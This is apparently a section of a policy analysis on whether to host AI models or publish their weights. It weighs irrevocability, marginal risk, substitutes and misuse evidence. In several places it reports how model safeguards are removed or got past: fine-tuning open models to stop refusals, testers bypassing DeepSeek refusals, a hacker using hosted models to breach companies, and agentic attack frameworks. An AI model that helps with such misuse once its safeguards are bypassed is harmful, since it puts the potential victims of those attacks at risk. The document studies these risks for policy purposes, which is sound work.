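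Developers may be too ready to deploy in either mode, because they receive much of the benefit and bear only part of the damage. A developer that counted only half the damage would treat *d* as 1.5 and publish irrevocably at any *μ* up to 0.667, twice the limit for society. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a developer that is too optimistic would still deploy too readily even if it had to pay for the harm afterwards, because it wouldn't expect to pay much. They propose that a regulator decide whether a model needs a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. For open weights, the regulator would have to require the trial before publication, while withdrawal is still possible.

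All these limits assume that a model is equally likely to cause harm, and causes equally serious harm, whether the developer hosts it or publishes its weights. Waiting may also cause irreversible harm, if people die because they lacked something the model would have provided.

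## Does open release make a permanent harm more likely?

A harm can be equally bad whether a model is openly released or hosted, but more likely in one case than the other. If publishing a model's weights made an engineered pandemic three times as likely, that would be a reason to host the model instead, even if withdrawing it always came too late. The indifference argument would then fail for a reason that doesn't depend on release being irrevocable.

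The three-rate model used the same rate of harm in both modes. The table below drops that assumption for the slow one-shot harm, and its right-hand column uses an invented rate three times as high. As before, protective measures take ten years on average, and withdrawal, where possible, takes one.

| Probability of the harm | Once in 50 years (*h* = 0.02) | Three times as often (*h* = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
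| **Developer can withdraw the model** | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| **Nobody can withdraw the model** | 16.7% | 37.5% |

A hosted model belongs in the top left cell, and a published model belongs in the bottom right if open release triples the rate. In that case, even if a developer could recall published weights, the harm would be almost three times as likely as under hosting (5.2% against 1.8%). A host that would never withdraw its model still runs a lower risk than a publisher (16.7% against 37.5%).

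### How much of the danger can a host stop?

Suppose the same people try to misuse a model whether it is hosted or openly released, and they can't switch to another model. If the host's safeguards prevent a share *q* of the harm they would otherwise cause, open release multiplies the rate of harm by 1/(1 − *q*). Safeguards that prevent two thirds of the harm give the factor of three in the table. If they prevent 90%, the factor is ten, and if they prevent 10%, it is about 1.1.

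The share of harm that safeguards prevent can be very different from the share of attempts they block. Suppose a hundred novices each have a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out a terrible attack with the model's full help, and one expert has a one-in-ten chance. Safeguards stop 90% of the novices but have only a 10% chance of stopping the expert. They block about 89% of all attempts, yet open release increases the expected number of successful attacks by only a fifth, from 0.091 to 0.11, because nearly all the danger comes from the expert.

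If the model instead raises each novice's chance to one in a hundred, open release increases the expected number almost sixfold, from 0.19 to 1.1. The effect of open release therefore depends heavily on who the attackers are and how much the model helps each kind. Zhang proposes that, before testing a model, developers describe the attackers they have in mind using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

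### Safeguards that users can remove

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that users can trivially disable content filters that a developer releases alongside a model's weights, though such filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to separate from it, but further training can undo the current ones within minutes.

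An unsophisticated user may not have to remove a model's safeguards, because other people publish altered copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The second finding is some of the best evidence that the deployment mode affects what people do, since offenders prefer altered open image generators even though hosted ones are easy to use. But it is a poor guide to an attack that only a few people could carry out, because this crime has many perpetrators and requires little skill.

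Some open models have few safeguards to remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in the summer of 2026. Safeguards barely interfered with the hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past the refusals.

### Unseen use, additional users and better tools

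A host can catch someone while they are still preparing an attack. If an attacker needs twenty sessions with a model, and each has a 5% chance of alerting the host, the host will notice 64% of such attackers before they finish. When attackers run the model on their own computers, no host is there to notice. The 64% is optimistic because real attackers can spread their work over several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. But even imperfect monitoring may deter people who are afraid of getting caught.

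Open release doesn't clearly give a model more users. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month, while Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Downloads aren't a count of users, since one copy can serve thousands of people and one person can download a model repeatedly. Most people who misuse AI on impulse would presumably use a hosted app. But open release does add users whom hosts have banned, users who don't want anyone to see their requests, and users who can't afford the best hosted models.

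AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in each. Low prices matter most for attacks that someone can repeat against thousands of targets, and much less for making a pathogen, because the laboratory would cost far more than the model.

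A published model can also become more dangerous after its release, as people build better tools around it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. The frameworks' makers had designed them to test an organisation's defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists six that the agency named. Compared with human attackers who lack them, the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn instantly from failure and cost little to run.

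Such tools can also work with hosted models, but a host can tighten its safeguards when a new tool appears. The developer of a published model has to predict what people will build over the following years.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had mostly tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would alter that version, so the researchers trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss themselves. OpenAI did not release these versions.

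The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Additional training brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's abilities. They then gave one version access to a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles.

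They compared the results with three leading open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally, and the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without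 hints.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model's biological capability is "High" if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach this level in biology or the equivalent level in hacking. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

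A month before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI deployed ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as having High capability in biology. It released gpt-oss only after finding that the model stayed below High even with its safeguards removed. OpenAI therefore accepted greater biological capability in the hosted product than in the open model, which makes sense only if it expected hosted safeguards to prevent some misuse.

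The unrestricted o3 represents a host whose safeguards always fail. If real safeguards sometimes work, attackers get less from o3 than the comparison assumes, and gpt-oss adds more. But the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated what gpt-oss adds. They also warn that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack and that some results were noisy. Several other methods they tried for improving the model's hacking each added no more than four percentage points, but they had only simple tools, a year before the frameworks that the NCSC described.

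### Filtering the training data

A developer could also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that attackers have little to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter flagged documents containing words associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the text in the main stage of training. In the lighter version, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

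The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and about as well as before on unrelated ones. They still lacked the removed knowledge after the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier kinds of built-in safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training for an attacker who already has the computers and the skill. They think finding good training material would be harder, since a fairly harmless research dataset on the same subjects had cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker can also get around the gap in a filtered model's knowledge by giving it a passage that contains the answer, which the model was able to use when the researchers tried this. Another kind of safeguard helped against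 this, but no safeguard they tested withstood retraining and supplied passages together. They note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

Later evidence about filtering is mixed. AISI cites work by Anthropic in which filtering reduced harmful capabilities and preserved useful ones. But OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as they would have expected without these steps. The results may differ because of how much data each team removed, since a model can still learn a fact that it sees half as often.

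Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can work for hacking. Defenders have to understand how attacks work, so a filter that removes everything useful to attackers also removes much of what defenders need.

Moonshot cut training data to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it prepared the model for release in October 2026. Constantin reports that the company measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on the uncut data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

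The cuts roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That would inconvenience an attacker who needs to break one particular system, but it makes little difference to one who can try another target. Without the cuts, the rest of the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of those. Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, and the released model scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival that scored 85.7%. But it still scored far higher than the model Moonshot had published in the summer.

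These cuts would also probably resist retraining less well than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed practice at hacking but left most of the background knowledge, and an attacker could supply the missing practice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training.

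Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had specifically trained its model GLM-5.3 in security work. In August it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Two weeks is enough to find some problems, but not to retrain a large model from scratch on filtered data.

### Hosted safeguards fail too

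Hosting a model lets its developer use safeguards, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British-US assessment, appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. It found that the hosted model's safeguards did not stop the model from trying to write exploits or attack networks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The same attack would take a human expert about twenty hours. For this kind of misuse, publishing the weights could hardly make the safeguards worse.

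The most capable hosted models completed the same attack in six or seven of ten attempts, with their safeguards switched off for the test. If real safeguards let through more than about one attacker in seven, such a model could enable more successful attacks than an open Kimi K3, assuming both had the same number of attackers. But a developer deciding how to deploy a model has to compare hosting it with publishing its weights. Even poor safeguards can reduce misuse of a hosted model, while publishing the weights gives attackers another way to use it.

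Criminals get useful work out of models with safeguards. Lawfare describes an OALABS Research investigation into a single hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least fourteen companies in partly automated attacks. The Amazon researchers also got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Lawfare, open models can't yet run whole campaigns from a simple request, but they speed up the work of expert users.

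According to the NCSC, attackers use both open and hosted models. It attributes the fall in their costs largely to the availability of frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without the developers' permission. A host that bans a reseller's account may stop many attackers at once, but it may not know who they are, and they can buy access elsewhere. Some attackers pay for resold access, which suggests that open models aren't yet good enough for everything they want to do, or that running them is too much trouble.

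Such reports are not enough to work out how much misuse each mode accounts for, and the NCSC gives no proportions. Hosts can search their records for misuse and publish what they find, but misuse of a downloaded model is usually discovered only if investigators recover the attacker's files. In the OALABS case, investigators had a copy of the hacker's working directory. Counts of known incidents therefore probably understate the role of open models.

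### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

No comparable record of attacks exists for biology, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Making a pathogen requires handling living cells as well as answering questions about them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, the research group Active Site tested whether models help with this practical work. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use AI models and the rest to use only the internet.

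Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Differences of this size could be due to chance. Using the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

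Novices benefited much more when the problems were on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, people with AI models were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts also tried. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. So *q* may be small for this kind of help, at least among people who were not trying to hide a crime.

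Neither trial can show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Even if none of the 77 people with AI had succeeded, the true success rate could have been as high as 4%. At that rate, if a thousand people a year seriously wanted to make a pathogen, forty would succeed. Detecting a one-in-10,000 chance of success would require a trial with tens of thousands of participants in a laboratory.

Small improvements can also multiply. If an attacker had to complete five independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about five times as likely to succeed. Across the plausible range for each step, that factor could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than a hundred. The calculation is crude, because someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next, but it shows that the trial leaves AI's effect on a long project very uncertain.

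The participants were also unlike the people who might cause a catastrophe. They had one summer rather than years, and they used models that are now more than a year old. The most dangerous users may not be novices. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a lot of money, but its anthrax attack still failed. A model that helped such a group find its mistake could be more dangerous than one that taught thousands of beginners to grow cells.

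### How firm the evidence is

It is fairly well established that open release makes harm from cyberattacks in general more likely when the model is more capable than attackers' other tools. Testers have bypassed the safeguards of open models with little effort, and the NCSC has seen attackers use them. The size of the effect is unknown, but it is smaller when the safeguards on hosted models are as weak as Kimi K3's were.

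The evidence is much weaker for the cyber harms that are permanent. The NCSC found that the attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. These attacks are mostly repeatable, and many victims can recover. More such attacks would probably cause some additional deaths, for example by disrupting hospitals. It is harder to say whether open release makes a months-long national blackout more likely, because the few groups that could cause one may be able to evade a host's safeguards or manage without a model.

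Open release plausibly makes permanent biological harm more likely, but nobody has measured the effect. Users can remove an open model's safeguards on biology just as they can on other subjects, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would very probably be more dangerous with its weights published. It is uncertain whether any model can do that. The gpt-oss tests suggest that the best open models of August 2025 could not, but later open models are more capable.

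A better experiment would compare the deployment modes directly. Researchers could give one group of novices a hosted model with its normal safeguards, another the same model with safeguards removed, and a third only the internet, then set all three the same harmless laboratory tasks. The two trials from February 2026 compared AI with the internet, so they measured how much models help, but not how much of that help a host can withhold.

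## Does it matter if other models will soon offer the same capability?

Withdrawing a hosted model hinders attackers only if they can't get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a developer withdraws a model after learning that people are using it to break into hospitals. If someone has already published an equally capable model, the attackers can download it and carry on. The published model is a substitute, meaning another model or tool that gives a user the same dangerous capability. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing substitutes already allow.

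Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the concept of added risk into the debate about open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They objected that researchers were measuring what open models could do without asking what people could already do without them. A language model might give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so does the internet. Their method has six steps: identify the threat and the likely attackers, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

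"Marginal" here means additional, not small. Readers confused the two often enough that the researchers corrected them in the comments on the blog AI Snake Oil. Their preliminary estimates of marginal risk varied a lot by type of misuse. In early 2024 they thought open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this. They thought open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a phone.

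### What a substitute does to the value of withdrawal

In the three-rate model of harm, withdrawal and protection, no substitute appears. Now suppose that other developers publish a substitute at rate *λ*, that it is as dangerous as the original, and that having both available is no more dangerous than having one. The table shows the probability of the slow one-shot harm, with *h* = 0.02, *r* = 1 and *s* = 0.1 as before. After an open release, this probability is 16.7% whatever *λ* is.

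| Average wait for a public substitute | Probability under hosting | Reduction compared with open release |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute (*λ* = 0) | 1.8% | 14.9 points |
| Ten years (*λ* = 0.1) | 9.8% | 6.8 points |
| One year (*λ* = 1) | 16.0% | 0.7 points |

Once the substitute is public, the remaining probability of harm is *p* = *h*/(*h* + *s*), or 16.7%, and the first developer can no longer change it. If that developer withdraws its model before then, the danger stops for a while and returns if the substitute arrives before protective measures do. With *λ* = 0.1 both are equally likely to come first, so the danger returns half the time. The probability of harm under hosting is therefore

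[*h* + *λp* + *rλp*/(*λ* + *s*)] / (*h* + *r* + *s* + *λ*)

At *λ* = 1, the indifference argument is nearly right in practice, but not because the harm is permanent. Withdrawing the model would be just as useless against a repairable harm if attackers could switch to another model.

A hosted substitute differs from a published one because its developer can withdraw it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about what to compare a model with. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro might be no more capable than a hosted model that attackers already use, but if the host withdrew that model, only the danger from Kimi would remain. The right comparison for the irrevocable part of the risk is therefore with other published models.

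### The first release above a danger level

If withdrawing a model does no good once a substitute has been published, the first developer to publish a sufficiently dangerous model makes withdrawal useless for all the others. In the table's example, the first open release raises the risk from 1.8% to 16.7%. A second release of an equally dangerous model adds no risk, so its developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

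This creates a problem when several developers reach the same level at about the same time. Suppose there are ten, and each will publish at a rate of 0.1 a year. Each developer then faces a combined rate of 0.9 a year at which the other nine will produce a substitute. If one developer alone holds back, the risk falls from 16.7% to 15.8%. If all ten hold back, and withdraw their models together after a warning, the risk falls to 1.8%. Each developer can conclude that its own restraint lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, although their joint restraint lowers it by about fifteen.

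The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls this reasoning uncooperative and compares it to the excuse that everyone else is doing it. The post accepts that excuse in some cases, but not when other people's lives are at stake. The calculation supports this complaint about developers as a group. The complaint is less useful to a developer that has tried and failed to get an agreement, because holding back alone achieves little here.

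A developer that expects someone else to publish a model with the same capability within a year can keep hosting its own and reconsider when that happens. If nobody publishes, it can still withdraw its model. An expected substitute is therefore a weaker reason to publish than an existing one, especially because predicting that somebody will publish can make it more likely that somebody does.

### How far behind are open models?

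In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and hosted models on December 3 using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines results from many tests. For each major open model, he looked for the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. It still led the open models with a score of 337, compared with 368 for the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

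Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. The research institute Epoch AI used its own combined index to estimate an average gap of four months for January to May 2026. In October 2025 it had estimated three months. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives six to seven months as of October 2026. In July, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

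The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real lag even longer.

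If these gaps were average waiting times for a substitute, 93 days would correspond to *λ* = 3.9 and six and a half months to *λ* = 1.8. The risk under hosting would then be 16.6% or 16.4%, hardly below that of open release. But this conversion overstates the risk under hosting in some cases, because a high general score doesn't make a model a substitute for every kind of attack. AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as hosted models from four months earlier at short hacking tasks, but only as good as one from nearly seven months earlier at long simulated attacks. AISI warns against extending these results to other capabilities, such as biology.

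The gap also measures how long open models take to catch up with hosted ones, but a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how soon someone else will publish an equivalent. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release. But four weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, no other open model had matched its score on Raschka's index. If none does for six months, Moonshot will have given attackers that long with a model they couldn't otherwise have downloaded.

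A published model is also a substitute only for groups that can use it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which a government can arrange much more easily than a small hospital or a lone criminal.

### Commey's model of who gets a substitute first

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this difference. A laboratory has a model that can help both attackers and defenders, and a planner who cares about society as a whole ranks the ways of releasing it. Three groups could use it:

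- Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model. They might steal weights, distil a hosted model, or use a foreign release.
- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources, and more of them become active when access is easy.
- Defenders are spread across many organisations, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. They can also look for substitutes, but may find them more slowly.

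The planner chooses among four policies. Controlled access keeps the model hosted or restricted to approved users. A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model early and lets everyone download it later. The laboratory can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that the default safeguards deter many opportunistic adversaries, but that sophisticated adversaries can remove them.

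Under controlled access, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries do so at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If *ρ* is the discount rate, the total discounted time that a group with rate *λ* has a substitute is

*λ* / [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)]

Under restriction, a group's discounted time with the capability grows with *λ*, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Adversaries therefore get more time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey calls this access inversion. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90.

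Releasing a model adds capability only for people who have not already found a substitute. After one year of restriction, 39% of sophisticated adversaries would still have no substitute, compared with 50% of defenders, so release would add more capability to defenders if the model is equally useful to both. But opportunistic adversaries rarely find substitutes, so they would get almost the full benefit of the model. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries.

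Faster substitution by adversaries always makes release more attractive compared with control, because control then withholds less from them. In a simplified version of the model this produces a reversal threshold

*λ*\* = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*)

Here *θ* is the welfare advantage control would have if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the start. With *ρ* = 0.35, release is better if adversaries take less than about 15 months on average to find a substitute when *θ* = 0.7, or less than four months when *θ* = 0.9. If *θ* is 1 or more, which could happen if opportunistic misuse is severe, control is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. If *θ* is zero or less, release is better even if they never find one.

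The defender-first window has value as a head start only if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of this is

[*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*)] × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)]

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. In the baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so a six-month window works 60% of the time. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*λ* = 4), even a one-year window works only 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

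The full model includes all four policies and assumes that a large capability gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. Commey ranked the policies at the baseline, then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy was best in each. The table gives these results and those for a wider set of input ranges.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best in, reference ranges | Best in, wide ranges |
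|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender-first window, then open weights** | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| **Open weights with safeguards** | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| **Controlled access** | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| **Open weights, minimal restrictions** | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. They also change a lot with the ranges used. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded weights. The defender-first window is best in 642 combinations in the reference ranges, but in 118 of those it leads by less than 0.01 units of welfare. The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as advice because it is close to the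 model's two-year maximum.

A planner could know exactly how fast adversaries find substitutes and still not know which option is best, because that also depends on the level of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly and the quarter where they find them fastest. It falls more, from 31.5% to 6.5%, as the assumed benefits of wider access rise.

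The baseline also disadvantages hosting by giving controlled access 18% of the defensive reach and less than a quarter of the benefits of open weights. These figures seem reasonable for a small programme of approved partners, but less so for a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users. The low rank of controlled access is therefore weak evidence against ordinary hosted deployment.

### Irrevocability as a one-time cost

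Commey represents irrevocability by subtracting a fixed amount from the welfare of an open release. The baseline amount is 0.38 for weights with safeguards and 0.52 for weights with minimal restrictions. Commey counts ordinary misuse separately, as a loss that continues over time. The fixed amount covers any further expected losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights.

But a developer's inability to withdraw a model does damage mainly by letting misuse continue, so the damage should depend on how much misuse there is and how long it would last. In Commey's model, the laboratory commits to a policy and never withdraws the AI model, so controlled access continues unchanged even if it goes badly. The fixed amount therefore has to represent all the damage that a withdrawal might have prevented.

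A simple calculation with Commey's baseline numbers shows how much the harm from being unable to withdraw a release could vary. After a release with safeguards, opportunistic misuse causes harm of 0.236 a year, or 0.67 in total after discounting. If the developer could withdraw the model after one year on average, the total would be 0.17. Being unable to withdraw it would therefore add 0.50, less the benefits people would lose if it were withdrawn. This is fairly close to Commey's fixed amount of 0.38. If misuse were four times as heavy, the added harm would be 2.0, but Commey's amount would stay the same.

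Public substitutes reduce the saving from withdrawal because misuse resumes when one arrives. The saving would fall from 0.50 to 0.07 if a substitute took one year to arrive on average, and to 0.01 if it took three months. A fixed penalty for being unable to stop misuse therefore makes open release look too good when the danger is severe and there are no substitutes, and too bad when substitutes are about to appear. Commey varies this penalty independently of both misuse and substitution speed across the 2,048 combinations, so some of them pair very heavy misuse with a very low penalty.

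Uncertainty makes the ability to withdraw a model more valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a released model causes no misuse and a 10% chance that it causes ten times the baseline amount. The expected misuse is still the baseline amount. But a developer who could withdraw the model would keep it available in the first case and end access in the second. Averaging the two cases leaves out the value of having this option.

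Commey's discount rate also matters when harm is permanent. At 0.35 a year, a loss ten years from now counts for 3% of the same loss today. That may suit the commercial value of software, which soon becomes obsolete, but it gives very little weight to deaths in the 2030s from a model published in 2026. None of the sensitivity tests varies this rate. Commey acknowledges that the social value of catastrophic outcomes is an input to the model, not a result, and leaves linking rare losses to the continued availability of weights for future work.

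### Many small steps

Judging each release against the models already available can hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose each new open model raises the hazard rate of a one-shot harm by 10% compared with the last. In the three-rate model, starting from *h* = 0.02 with no withdrawal, no single release adds more than 2.4 percentage points to the probability of harm, but twenty releases raise it from 16.7% to 57%.

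Small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls it a "slippery slope" and opposes making an open release depend on a comparison with the previous one. The problem is worse for open models because nobody can withdraw them. If people discover after the twentieth release that the total risk is too high, withdrawing a hosted model will not help because the open models will still be available.

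Part of the answer is to compare models with a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use, and recommends that they do. After twenty releases, a developer using the first baseline would count all the risk those releases had added, while one using the second would count only the risk added by its own model.

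The *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before anyone measures marginal risk. If the limit were 20% in the example above, the third release would be too dangerous, although it adds only 1.5 percentage points. The report also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. If protective measures came ten times as fast by the twentieth release, the probability would be 12% instead of 57%.

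A fixed limit on total risk works best if it binds every developer. If others have already pushed the total above the limit, a developer that respects it may have to withhold a model that would add almost no risk. It therefore makes sense to report both the total risk, to judge whether the situation is acceptable, and the marginal risk, to judge how much one developer can do about it.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for the most intensive testing of open models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter treatment of those well below them. This saves effort, but a model well below the frontier in 2028 could be more dangerous than anything available in 2026 and still get only a light review, because the level of scrutiny depends on relative rank.

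A clause on marginal risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says that OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

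The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak if the other developer has published its model's weights. Users can strip the safeguards from a published model, so OpenAI could weaken its hosted safeguards considerably and still be more protective than the other developer. The main limit on OpenAI would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI would judge itself.

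*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that when a company lowers its safeguards after a competitor does so, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Accidental harm, such as harm from bad health advice, probably becomes more common as more people use poorly protected models. Deliberate attacks could also increase, because the existence of a market for resold access to hosted models suggests that open models aren't perfect substitutes for them. According to the analysis, one company lowering its safeguards could also lead many others to do so at once.

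### Using the delay

Even if a substitute is certain to come, people can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation forever would fail and require increasingly invasive controls. The most capable models get more expensive to train each year, but the cost of reproducing any given level of capability falls quickly. A government trying to stop people from using AI to engineer smallpox has to restrict a fixed level of capability that more and more people will be able to reach.

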